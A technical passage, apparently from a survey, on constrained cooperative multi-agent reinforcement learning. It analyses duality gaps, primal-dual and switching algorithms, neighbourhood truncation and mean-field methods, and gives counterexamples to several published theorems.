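Some policy produces a given table of non-negative frequencies exactly when, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a\nu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)P(s'|s,a),$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. In other words, visits to a state have to match the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. The objective, the limits and these conditions are all linear, so the whole problem is a linear program, and a linear program with a solution has no duality gap.

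Because the conditions are linear, a single agent always has a policy whose reward and cost are the average of any two others'. Suppose one policy earns 10 at a cost of 20 and another earns nothing at no cost. The average of their frequency tables also satisfies the conditions, so some policy earns 5 at a cost of 10. A Lagrange multiplier can only select policies that no mixture of other policies beats. If every mixture is itself available as a policy, the best feasible policy is always one that a multiplier can select.

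### Two transmitters

A team can't always split the difference. As an illustration, suppose two transmitters share a radio channel for one time slot. They earn 1 if exactly one of them sends and 0 otherwise. To save power, each may send with probability at most 1/2. If they decide independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac12-2\big(\tfrac12-p\big)\big(\tfrac12-q\big).$$

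Within the limits, neither bracket is negative, so the reward is at most 1/2. But if both transmitters can see the same coin flip, one can send on heads and the other on tails. Each then sends half the time, and they earn a reward of 1.

With multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the two limits, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L=p+q-2pq+\lambda_1\big(\tfrac12-p\big)+\lambda_2\big(\tfrac12-q\big).$$

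The Lagrangian equals $1+(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)/2$ if only the first transmitter sends and $1+(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/2$ if only the second does. For any multipliers, the larger of these values is at least 1. When both multipliers are 1/2, no choice of $p$ and $q$ makes the Lagrangian exceed 1. The dual value is therefore 1, and the duality gap is 1/2.

As in the first section's example, the right multipliers produce a tie, here between the two policies in which one transmitter always sends and the other never does. Each policy breaks a limit, and if the transmitters mix the two independently, they sometimes both send or both stay silent. If each sends with probability 1/2, the Lagrangian is only 1/2, so a learner that maximises it moves away from this policy, even though no feasible product policy earns more.

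Chen and colleagues trace the gap to an extra condition on the visit frequencies. For a product policy, every state, joint action and agent $m$ must satisfy

$$\nu(s,\mathbf a)\,\nu(s)=\nu_m(s,a_m)\,\nu_{-m}(s,\mathbf a_{-m}),$$

where $\nu(s)$ is the total for the state, $\nu_m$ the frequency of agent $m$'s own action and $\nu_{-m}$ the frequency of the others' joint action. This equality is quadratic. For the transmitters, it means that the probability that both send times the probability that neither does must equal the product of the probabilities that only one or only the other sends. The shared coin gives 0 on one side and 1/4 on the other.

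Without the quadratic equalities, the problem is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Cooperative learning without cost limits is also solvable in polynomial time, since some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. Chen and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem with both the quadratic equalities and cost limits.

Their analysis also shows that the duality gap is exactly the return a team loses when its agents randomise independently instead of jointly. With the multipliers fixed, the team faces an ordinary reward problem, which has an optimal deterministic policy. Agents can follow that policy without shared randomness. Independent agents can therefore reach the same Lagrangian value as a coordinator for every choice of multipliers, and the dual value is the best feasible return of a team that can randomise jointly. The gap is zero if some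 optimal joint policy is a product policy, such as a deterministic one, or if the rewards, costs and dynamics all separate by agent.

### The matching example

Chen and colleagues' proof uses an example with two agents, one state and a discount factor of 1/2. At every step, each agent chooses 0 or 1, and they earn 1 if their choices match. One safety score counts the steps on which both choose 0, and the other counts those on which both choose 1. Each discounted score must reach at least 1/8 out of a possible 2. The agents could be two robots that have to work together at one of two sites at a time without neglecting either site.

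The best independent policy has both agents choose 0 with probability 1/4, or both with probability 3/4. It earns $2\times(\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac9{16})=\tfrac54$. With a shared coin the agents always match and earn 2, so the gap is 3/4. The dual function is

$$2+2\max(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)-\tfrac18(\lambda_1+\lambda_2),$$

which is lowest when both multipliers are zero. The correct price on neglecting a site is therefore nothing, and at that price the agents may as well stay at one site forever.

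Chen and colleagues analyse a primal-dual method that solves the team's reward problem almost exactly at each price, then measures the safety scores and adjusts the multipliers. Its output is a policy drawn at random from the $T$ iterations. The expected return falls short of the best product policy by at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$. For the violations they state the bound

$$\sum_k\Lambda_k\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \xi_k-V_k)\big]\ \le\ \frac{C}{\sqrt T}+2\Delta,\qquad \Lambda_k=\frac{2}{\delta_k}\Big(\frac1{1-\gamma}+\Delta\Big).$$

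Here $V_k$ is the $k$-th safety score, $\xi_k$ its threshold, $\delta_k$ the slack that some policy attains, $\Lambda_k$ the cap on the multiplier, and $C$ a constant that does not depend on $T$. Longer training shrinks only the first term and leaves a term of twice the gap, so violations can persist. With one constraint, dividing the remaining term by the cap limits the violation to at most half the slack. To set the caps so that this holds, a designer has to know the gap or use its upper bound, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

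The bound is too optimistic as stated, and the matching example contradicts it. In that example, the method alternates between two policies, both agents always choosing 0 and both always choosing 1, and each policy misses one threshold by 0.125. Agents that choose at random have a slack of 3/8 on both scores, and with that slack the bound allows a total violation of only 0.102 in the long run. The error is in the last step of the proof, which compares the multipliers with a reference value. That value has to stay the same throughout the run, but the proof changes it between iterations depending on which constraint the current policy violates.

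With a fixed reference value, the argument bounds how far the average scores over the run violate the constraints, which is the same kind of guarantee that FedNPG has. The term $2\Delta$ is unnecessary for these averages, because a team that randomises jointly can achieve the dual value. In the matching example, half the policies favour one site and half favour the other, so the average scores are both 1 and the average return is 2. These averages match what the team would achieve with a shared coin, although every policy in the run is infeasible.

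Stationarity guarantees, like the one for Safe Dec-PG, can hold even when the duality gap is positive, because they do not establish how a stationary point compares with the dual value or the best feasible policy.

### Switching between reward and safety

Chen and colleagues also propose a decentralised primal algorithm, which avoids the duality gap by not using multipliers. Like the federated method of Luo and colleagues, it switches between objectives. Each iteration goes as follows:

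1. The agents estimate the safety scores one at a time, in random order. The first score that misses its threshold by more than a tolerance becomes the target. If none does, the target is the reward.
2. Each agent $m$ estimates $Q_m(s,a)$, the long-run value of the target if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the others follow their current policies.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\alpha Q_m(s,a))$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

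The output is a policy drawn from the iterations in which the reward was the target. Since each agent changes only its own probabilities, the result is always a product policy.

The drawback is that each agent judges its actions by averaging over what the others might do. Let $A(s,\mathbf a)$ be the advantage of a joint action and $A_m(s,a_m)$ that of agent $m$'s action on its own. The advantage gap is the largest difference between the joint advantage and the sum of the individual ones:

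$$\zeta=\sup_{\pi,s,\mathbf a}\Big|A(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_mA_m(s,a_m)\Big|.$$

MACPO avoids this problem because each agent's term in the algorithm's identity accounts for the actions of the agents before it. For the transmitters, the advantage gap is 2 because, when both are silent, each could gain 1 by sending alone, but they gain nothing if both send.

With $M$ agents, the shortfall in return and each constraint violation are at most of order

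$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{T(1-\gamma)^5}}+\frac{\zeta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the advantage gap of the reward in the bound on return, and the largest one among the safety scores in the bound on violations. The second term never shrinks, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it is 10,000 times the advantage gap. It vanishes only if the value functions split into a suitable sum of terms for the individual agents.

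In the matching example, the theorem is uninformative because its error term for the return is 8 and no policy earns more than 2. The algorithm still works there if the agents start fairly close to the optimal policy, in which each chooses 0 with probability 1/4. Chen and colleagues prove separately that, with exact values and a step size of 0.001, each agent's probability is then within 0.014 of 1/4 after about 51,000 updates. In simulations, the policies were feasible after 2,500. But if both agents start by choosing 0 and 1 equally often, the most obvious starting point, both actions look equally good to each agent, so their policies never change and they earn 1 instead of 5/4.

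In a variant of the example, the primal-dual method succeeds and the switching method can fail. The agents earn a reward only when both choose 0, and the only safety requirement is that they match at least 90% of the time. The best joint policy, both choosing 0, is deterministic, so there is no gap, and the primal-dual method finds it in the first iteration. The switching method fails whenever the two agents' initial probabilities of choosing 0 add up to 1. If one agent usually chooses 0, the other usually chooses 1, and each shifts towards the other's usual choice. Both approach even odds, where they match only half the time and neither gains by changing alone.

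Noise would eventually push the agents off this path, though not necessarily in a good direction. If the two probabilities add up to slightly less than 1, the same update rule leads both agents towards choosing 1. They then match often enough but earn less than 1% of the best return.

Although the method's updates are local, running it on a network also requires the agents to coordinate. They all need the same target in each iteration, so they have to use the same random order and agree on their estimates. If two agents' estimates fall on different sides of a threshold, one may work on safety while the other pursues reward. To run the policy drawn at the end, the agents also have to pick the same iteration.

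### Theorems that seem to disagree

Several theorems seem to rule out a duality gap. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) states that there is no gap for cooperating agents with different partial observations. Each agent may remember everything it has seen and done, but the agents randomise independently, with "no common randomness". The theorem requires countably many observations, finitely many actions, bounded constraint costs and an objective cost bounded from below.

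If the process ends after one slot, the two transmitters meet all these conditions but have a gap of 1/2, so the theorem can't be right as stated. Its proof needs a way of averaging policies that keeps the agents independent and makes the Lagrangian linear. The Lagrangian is linear when whole team policies are averaged, but the agents are then no longer independent. Averaging each agent's action probabilities separately keeps them independent but loses the linearity.

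Khan and Subramanian (2025) write instead, in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, that independent randomisation generally produces a non-convex set of visit frequencies, so duality may fail. The set becomes convex if the team draws its whole joint policy at random before it starts. A longer 2023 paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, uses the original theorem to justify a centrally trained primal-dual method, so the method's theoretical basis also depends on such a joint draw.

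In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion as Chen and colleagues in a broader setting. In a Markov potential game, each agent has its own reward, but when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. A cooperative team is the special case in which the potential is the shared return. Alatur and colleagues prove that these games can have a duality gap when coupled constraints are added, and they warn that multiplier methods may return unsafe policies.

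Their alternative, like MACPO, has the agents take turns. Each agent solves its own CMDP, which has no duality gap, while the others keep their policies fixed. The team then adopts the change that brings the largest improvement. The method starts from a feasible policy and keeps every later policy feasible. It returns a single product policy that is approximately a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain much by changing its own policy within the constraints. If the agents must learn the game while staying safe, the bound on the number of samples grows with the tenth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 1,024.

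A Nash equilibrium can be safe and still earn nothing. In the variant of the matching example, this happens when both agents choose 1. Neither agent can earn anything by changing alone, so a team that starts there stays there. Without a coordinator, the agents also have to find out over the network whose improvement is the largest. According to *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025), Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) later removed the need for this coordination. Their method still needs a feasible start.

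Feng and colleagues return to multipliers and state that a potential game with one shared constraint has no duality gap if every agent can bring the team's cost below the limit, with some slack, whatever the others do. This condition is demanding, especially for large teams, because each agent must be able to make up for all the others on its own. Contrary to their claim, there can be a gap even when the condition holds.

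Suppose two robots lift a beam. The team earns 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise, each lift uses 1 unit of energy, and the team may use 1.2 units per step on average. If either robot rests, the team uses at least 0.2 units less than the limit, so Slater's condition holds. With a shared random signal, the robots can lift together 60% of the time and earn 0.6 per step on average. If they choose independently, they earn at most 0.36, by each lifting with probability 0.6. The dual value is 0.6, reached at a multiplier of 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.24. The published proof that the gap is zero assumes that the trajectory distributions of the available policies form a convex set, which is not true of product policies.

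The algorithm of Feng and colleagues repeatedly finds a Nash equilibrium at the current multiplier and then adjusts the multiplier. Most of its convergence proof is still valid, because it needs duality only for one agent while the others stay fixed. The bound on violations is not valid, because the proof lets the reference value for the multiplier change during the run. The proof by Chen and colleagues has the same error. In the beam example, both robots lifting is an equilibrium at any multiplier up to 1, and both resting is the only equilibrium above 1. If the solver picks lifting whenever that is an equilibrium, the multiplier stays near 1 and the robots lift in 60% of the iterations. Average energy use is exactly 1.2, but a policy drawn from the run has a 60% chance of being one that uses 2 units at every step.

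| Result | Policies allowed | Output | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Independent, based on the current state | Product policy drawn from the run | Can be positive |
| Khan and Subramanian, 2023 | Independent, with memory | None, existence only | Stated to be zero, but the transmitters contradict this |
| Khan and Subramanian, 2025 | One random draw for the whole team | None, equivalence of policy classes | Convexity restored by the joint draw |
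| Alatur and colleagues | Independent, may depend on the time step | One feasible product policy | Can be positive |
| Feng and colleagues | Independent, based on the current state | Product policy drawn from the run | Stated to be zero, but the beam contradicts this |

### A shared coin or a shared clock

Agents can, in principle, close the gap by sharing a source of randomness. Khan and Subramanian prove that, with finitely many possible observations, a team that randomly draws a deterministic team policy once at the start can match the visit frequencies of a coordinator that sees the common observations and randomises at every step. They note that one agent could make the draw and send the result to the others.

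But as with the policy that FedNPG returns, a single draw meets the limits only on average, so the transmitters need a fresh draw for every slot, or at least for every short episode. They can use a pseudo-random number generator for this, since agents with the same seed and step count compute the same sequence of coin tosses without exchanging messages.

Agents that start without a common seed can agree on one over the network. Each agent proposes a random number and forwards the proposal from the agent with the lowest identifier it has heard of. On a ring of 100 agents with two-way links, all agents have the same seed after 50 steps, far sooner than averaging would bring them close to agreement. The agents need distinct identifiers and an upper limit on how far apart they can be, so that they know when to stop. After that, they can keep using the seed even if every link fails.

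The step count is more fragile. If the two transmitters take turns by the clock and one is a single step off, both send in the same slots and earn nothing, which is worse than not coordinating at all. If they use pseudo-random tosses instead, the same error makes their choices effectively independent, and they earn 1/2. They would still send simultaneously in a quarter of the slots, so if simultaneous sending were a safety violation, a small clock error could make the policy exceed a limit it was supposed to satisfy.

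Agents also have to learn to agree on what each coin toss means. One way is for each agent to save its own policy from every iteration of a primal-dual run. During operation, the shared seed then picks one iteration number for everyone. For the transmitters, the saved policies alternate between one sending and the other sending, so the team gets a reward of 1 and each transmitter sends half the time. If the agents picked iteration numbers separately, their choices would be independent again and the reward would be 1/2. The method requires memory for many policies, and its guarantee assumes that the team finds a nearly optimal joint policy for every value of the multiplier, which local gradient steps do not ensure.

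Policies that depend on the time step can sometimes replace the coin. In the matching example, both agents can choose 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 1/2, the first step counts for as much as all the later ones together, so both safety scores are 1 and the return is 2. The gap of 3/4 exists only because the policies in the example cannot depend on the time step. Using the time step doesn't help when a decision arises only once, as it does for the transmitters with a single slot. Alatur and colleagues allow policies that depend on the time step and still find a gap.

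Agents can use multipliers instead of a clock to time their switches between tasks, if they keep updating the multipliers while they act. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that have to cover several areas, where a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may visit one area and neglect another. Its policies take the current multipliers as an input. When an area goes unvisited, its multiplier rises until an agent goes there, so the team covers all the areas over time, which no fixed choice would achieve. If agents hold separate copies of the multipliers, small differences between the copies matter most near the point where behaviour switches, because one agent may change its task before another does.

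## Learning from a limited neighbourhood

Most of the methods so far, from the networked actor-critic to Safe Dec-PG, require every agent to observe the global state, which is hard on a sparse network. On a ring of 100 agents, information from the far side takes 50 exchanges to arrive, so agents that send one message per time step act on information that is up to 50 steps old. Even if messages were instant, there would be too many joint states to learn from. Twenty agents with 10 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, and a table of values needs at least one entry for each.

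### Planning with only local observations

The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is the standard model of a team whose members see different things. After every step, each agent receives its own observation, and it chooses its actions based on the history of what it has seen. A single agent can condense its history into a probability for each possible state and plan from those probabilities. Teammates can't do this together, because their histories differ and none knows what the others have seen, so each agent's plan has to account for all the histories the others might have.

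The number of plans grows extremely fast. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts five times can face 31 different histories, so it has $2^{31}$ deterministic plans, about two billion. Two such agents have about $5\times10^{18}$ pairs of plans. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best pair over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

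Deciding whether a team can keep an expected cost below a safety limit is the same problem with cost in place of reward. In the worst case, it is therefore intractable even to find out whether a feasible policy exists.

Large teams can be hard to control even when every agent observes the full state. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) cites older results showing that control problems whose state space is a product of many small ones are intractable in general. These are worst-case results, and physical networks usually have more structure. A traffic jam, for example, can reach a distant junction only by spreading through the junctions in between.

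### Influence that travels one link at a time

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) prove this observation as a theorem in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. In their model, each agent has its own state, and its next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Its reward, between 0 and $\bar r$, depends on its own state and action, and its policy depends only on its own state.

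Let $Q_i(s,\mathbf a)$ be the discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect when the team starts in joint state $s$ with joint action $\mathbf a$. Now compare two starting situations that agree for every agent in the κ-hop neighbourhood of agent $i$, meaning all agents at most κ links away, and differ arbitrarily beyond it. The difference needs more than κ steps to reach agent $i$. After that, it can change the reward by at most $\bar r$ per step, so

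$$\big|Q_i(s,\mathbf a)-Q_i(s',\mathbf a')\big|\ \le\ \sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r\ =\ \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

This is the exponential-decay property, and later work such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) relies on it in the same form. It allows an agent to pretend that everyone outside its neighbourhood is in some fixed state. The truncated Q-function that results has far fewer inputs, and its error is at most the bound above. With $\bar r=1$, the largest possible value is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, and the bound comes to:

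| κ | Agents covered on a long ring | Error bound, γ = 0.9 | Error bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.1 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.6 | 96.1 |
| 10 | 21 | 3.1 | 89.5 |
| 20 | 41 | 1.1 | 81.0 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.05 | 59.9 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.0002 | 36.2 |

Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% of the largest value takes κ = 43 hops at $\gamma=0.9$ and 458 at $\gamma=0.99$. But the table to be learned grows steeply with κ. If every agent has two states and two actions, a table for κ = 3 has 16,384 entries on a ring and about $10^{15}$ entries on a square grid, where three hops reach 25 agents.

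The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a disturbance crosses a link at every step without losing strength. Qu and colleagues show that the decay is faster if each agent's own state and action settle quickly into their long-run frequencies. If the distance from those frequencies is at most $\mu^t$ after $t$ steps, the decay rate per link improves from $\gamma$ to $\gamma\mu$. With $\mu=0.8$, the bound for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=10$ falls from 89.5 to 0.74. However, the $\mu^t$ limit must hold from every starting state and under every policy, and a designer rarely knows $\mu$ in advance.

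Qu and colleagues build an actor-critic method on these truncated functions. Each agent learns its own function from the states and actions in its neighbourhood, then updates its policy using the sum of its neighbours' values. The policies approach a stationary point up to an error that shrinks as $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. Agents communicate only within κ hops during training and not at all afterwards. With κ = 0, the method reduces to independent learning.

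A stationary point may still perform much worse than the best centralised policy. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the gap between κ-hop policies and that optimum, even when agents' influence on each other fades only polynomially with distance. Neither work includes cost limits.

### Sending multipliers to the neighbourhood

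*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the constraint that each agent $i$ must keep a safety score $g_i$ at or above zero. The score depends on how often the agent visits each of its own states and takes each action there. The constraint can limit an ordinary expected cost, or it can set a requirement that no sum of costs can express, such as a minimum on how evenly the agent spreads its time over its states.

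Each iteration has four steps:

1. The agents run their current policies, and each collects the states and actions of the agents within κ hops.
2. Each agent estimates its own visit frequencies. From these it computes its safety score and learns two truncated Q-functions, $\hat Q_{f_i}$ for its part of the team's objective and $\hat Q_{g_i}$ for its safety score.
3. It sets its multiplier to $\mu_i=[-\eta\,g_i/n]_0^{\bar\mu}$, where $n$ is the number of agents, $\eta$ a step size and $\bar\mu$ a cap.
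4. It sends $\mu_i$ and its Q-values along the recorded runs to the agents within κ hops. Each agent then changes its policy to increase $\frac1n\sum_j(\hat Q_{f_j}+\mu_j\hat Q_{g_j})$, summed over its neighbourhood.

A robot whose teammates bump into it can therefore tell nearby robots how serious a bump is. It doesn't have to keep a copy of every robot's policy, as it would in Safe Dec-PG. It computes the score from its own data, so truncation doesn't affect how it detects its own violations, only how its teammates respond. The policies may use the states of agents up to κ hops away, so the agents have to keep communicating after training.

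Unlike the usual update, the rule in the third step has no memory, so a multiplier can stay positive only if the constraint stays slightly violated. The damping in Safe Dec-PG has the same drawback. In the theorem, $\eta$ grows with the cube root of the number of iterations, so reducing the violation to a tenth takes a thousand times as many iterations.

Ying and colleagues measure squared distance from stationarity. With exact values, this measure falls to order $T^{-2/3}$ at some iteration among the first $T$, plus a truncation error of order $\phi_0^{2\kappa}$, where $\phi_0<1$ is the rate at which influence fades per link. When agents learn from samples, they need about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ samples to reduce the first term to $\varepsilon$. In terms of distance rather than squared distance, the sample count is about $\varepsilon^{-7}$, slightly worse than the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ of Safe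 Dec-PG, though the two measures are not identical. As with Safe Dec-PG, a violated constraint no longer adds to the measure once its multiplier reaches the cap. The proof assumes that a stationary point with multipliers below the cap exists, but does not assume that the agents find it.

The bound on the gradient's truncation error also grows with the multipliers. It is proportional to $(1+\max_i\mu_i)\,\phi_0^{\kappa}$, so it is ten times larger with a maximum multiplier of 9 than with 0. If influence halves with every link, the neighbourhood must extend three or four hops further to offset this. The gradient is therefore less reliable when a constraint is hard to satisfy, because its multiplier is then large.

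### How strong the influence may be

Ying and colleagues do not require influence to pass only between neighbours, but they do limit its strength. Let $M_{ij}$ be the most that agent $j$ can change agent $i$'s next-state probabilities by changing its own state and action. It adds up the absolute changes over all states, so it is at most 2. With $d(i,j)$ for the number of links between the agents, the assumption is that for some $\omega>0$, every agent $i$ satisfies

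$$\sum_j e^{\omega d(i,j)}M_{ij}\ \le\ \chi\ <\ \frac2\gamma,\qquad \phi_0=e^{-\omega}.$$

The sum includes agent $i$'s influence on itself. A robot whose current position and action fully determine its next position already has $M_{ii}=2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, that leaves about 0.02 for all other agents combined, a hundredth of the maximum for a single agent. A teammate that can block the robot's path exceeds this limit by itself, so the assumption rules out many of the physical interactions that make a team dangerous.

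The bound is also wrong, because its assumption restricts physical influence but not influence through policies. Suppose three lorries drive in convoy with κ = 1, and each has full control of its own speed. Then $M_{ij}=0$ between different lorries, so the assumption holds for any $\omega$ and the claimed gradient error can be as small as one likes. If the second lorry copies the speed of the first and the third copies the second, the first lorry's choices determine whether the convoy meets a speed limit placed on the third. However, the first lorry never receives the third's multiplier, so its truncated gradient for this constraint is zero even though the true gradient is not.

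The argument works for agents that act only on their own state. When agents' policies depend on their neighbours' states, a larger κ does not solve the problem in general. For example, with κ = 2, a lorry can copy the one two places ahead, and a convoy of five fails in the same way.

*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* gives a condition for locality that adds the direct effect of states on next states to the effect of actions, weighted by how strongly the policy reacts to states. For softmax policies, the strength of that reaction has an upper bound inversely proportional to the temperature, which sets how random the policy is. More random policies therefore make the problem more local. This can conflict with safety, because a robot that has to brake for an obstacle must react sharply to what it sees.

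Dai, Wang and colleagues, who also developed DSPD, study a related coupling in which an agent's policy includes the parameters of agents several hops away. They derive the correct gradient for this case, but only for the reward.

In the largest test by Ying and colleagues, 20 pistons had to work together to move a ball from right to left, and each could see the ball only when it was nearby. Training converged in fewer iterations with κ = 3 than with κ = 1, but performance was comparable. Twenty agents is a large team for this literature; Lu and colleagues tested Safe Dec-PG with five. The constraint set a minimum on how evenly each piston spread its time over its states, which has little to do with preventing harm. On two other problems with ordinary costs, Ying and colleagues report better results than centralised and decentralised versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

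### Taking turns within a neighbourhood

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from sequential updates like those of MACPO. Each agent estimates the advantage of its actions from information within κ hops and accounts for the truncation error when it updates its policy. They prove that agents updating κ-hop policies in turn can improve the team's return and satisfy the safety constraints. This is a stronger kind of result than convergence to a stationary point because it directly concerns the safety constraints.

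It rests on two assumptions about how influence fades with distance. Truncation also makes MACPO's small steps even smaller. If the team has a slack of 2 and truncation could hide a cost increase of 1.5, only 0.5 remains for the update. Agents must still agree on an update order, and a full round on a ring of 100 agents takes 100 turns. Agents with well-separated neighbourhoods might be able to update at the same time, but a proof for sequential updates does not show this.

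The practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, is a truncated version of MAPPO-Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 2024 on simulated robots whose body parts belong to different agents, including a four-legged Ant with one agent per leg. With κ of 3 or more, Scal-MAPPO-L performed nearly as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian, and better on some tasks.

The Ant result is weak evidence about truncation. The robot's legs have two joints each and meet at one torso, so three hops reach the whole robot, whether one counts legs or joints. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the results as promising for large environments, but an experiment with four agents can't establish that. A better test would keep κ at 3 and increase the team to 50 or 100 agents.

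### Where truncation fails

Truncation works best if agents that endanger each other are also close in the communication graph. Two drones on a collision course may be ten radio links apart, and with κ = 3 neither receives the other's multiplier. Ying and colleagues measure distance on the communication graph, so their assumption that influence decays with distance fails if such a pair can strongly affect each other.

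A collision constraint is also hard to write as a score on one agent's own state. If two drones each include the gap between them in their state, a single gust of wind can change both states at once. This violates the theory's requirement that the agents' next states be independent given the current joint state and action.

Dense graphs leave little room for truncation. In the traffic task of Zheng and colleagues, six outlying regions all connect to one central region, so every region is within two hops of every other. For an outlying region, the only smaller radius that still includes a neighbour is κ = 1, where the general bound at $\gamma=0.9$ is 81% of the largest possible value.

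A discount factor near one weakens nearly every bound in this area. For example, Ying and colleagues also bound how much an agent's visit frequencies change when policies that depend weakly on distant states are replaced by policies that don't depend on them. With 20 agents, $\gamma=0.99$ and a dependence on distant states of $0.5^\kappa$, the bound is $200{,}000\times0.5^\kappa$. The discounted visits add up to 100, so two sets of frequencies can differ by at most 200. The bound exceeds 200, and is therefore uninformative, for any κ below 10.

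Faster control loops also bring the per-step discount factor closer to one. A discount of 0.9 per second becomes 0.9895 per step at ten steps per second. The general bound still assumes that a disturbance can cross a link at every step, however short the step is.

If the team maximises its long-run average reward, there is no discounting, so distant events count in full however late their effects arrive. The decay must therefore come from the dynamics. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) uses an additional sufficient condition to ensure this decay. The condition in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* is weaker than a standard one that limits the total influence on each agent, so it covers more systems.

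Truncation also doesn't remove the need for a team-wide multiplier when agents share a cost limit. As in the first section's example of three agents, an agent that sees only part of the team's cost may lower its multiplier while the team is over the limit. More accurate Q-functions would not fix this, because the agent would still lack the total cost across all agents.

### A crowd of identical agents

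Mean-field methods scale differently and suit dense teams, in which every agent affects every other a little. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, consider $N$ interchangeable agents with the same reward, cost and transition functions and the same policy. Agents affect one another only through the fraction of the population in each state and the fraction taking each action. In an infinite population these fractions evolve predictably, so the learner needs to track only the fractions and one representative agent.

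In a finite population the shares fluctuate, which changes the expected reward and cost by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. A policy that just meets the cost limit in the infinite population may therefore exceed it with $N$ agents. Mondal and colleagues solve the infinite-population problem with the limit tightened by the largest possible cost error, and prove that the resulting policy satisfies the original limit with $N$ agents. If 100 agents need a margin of 1, then 10,000 agents need a margin of 0.1. The approximation improves as the team grows, whereas most of the earlier bounds get worse with more agents.

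They also claim that the return is within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the best, but this can fail. Suppose vehicles choose once between driving on the left and on the right, and the reward is the share that drives on the right. The cost is exactly at the limit if all drive on the right, well below it if all drive on the left, and well above it if they mix. Having all vehicles drive on the right is therefore feasible and gives a return of 1. Any tightening of the limit rules this out and leaves only policies under which most vehicles drive on the left, so the return stays below 1/2 however large the population is.

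The proof assumes that the best return is a concave function of the limit. This is true for a single agent but may not hold for independent agents, for the same reason that they can have a duality gap. The safety guarantee does not depend on this assumption.

Mondal and colleagues also need the crowd's influence to be weak. If $L_P$ measures how strongly the population shares affect an agent's transitions and $L_Q$ how strongly they affect its policy, the condition is

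$$\gamma\,\big(1+2L_P+L_Q(1+L_P)\big)<1.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the condition allows the two effects to contribute only about 0.01 together, so a policy that steers vehicles away from crowded roads would probably violate it. The test by Mondal and colleagues, in which firms invest in product quality and improvement gets harder as average quality rises, also violates the condition: with a discount factor of 0.9, the left side is at least 2.5. The approximation still improved as the number of firms grew, and the cost stayed below its limit, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

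Mondal and colleagues also give a learning algorithm, but its guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with the cube of $N$. The algorithm is guaranteed to meet the cost limit only on average over all the policies in the run. The limit also applies to the population's average cost, so a particular agent's cost can exceed it.

The method also needs global information, because every agent's policy takes the state shares of the whole population as an input. On a sparse network, the agents would have to compute these shares by averaging. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reduces this need by combining the two approaches. By the same decay argument, agents on its network of states need mainly the shares in states within a few links of their own. The combined method has no cost limits and still requires agents in the same state to be interchangeable. That assumption is reasonable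 for a fleet of identical taxis but not for three robots that must push one package from different sides.

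## Changing, one-way and unreliable links

An agent that listens only to its neighbourhood still depends on its links. Most of the theorems so far also require each link to carry messages in both directions, which radio links often fail to do. A drone with a powerful transmitter may reach a ground robot whose own transmitter is too weak to reply, and a robot that drives behind a metal shelf can lose contact for minutes.

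### Weights that cannot balance

Averaging with neighbours finds the true team average only if the columns of the mixing matrix sum to 1, and one-way links can make that impossible. Suppose that, at some step, the only working link runs from agent A to agent B. A receives nothing, so it keeps its own value with a weight of 1. A's column then already sums to 1, so B would have to ignore A's message by giving it a weight of zero. If B uses the message anyway, the team's total changes. For example, if A, B and C have costs of 3, 5 and 6, and B replaces its 5 with 4, the average of 3 and 5, the total drops from 14 to 13.

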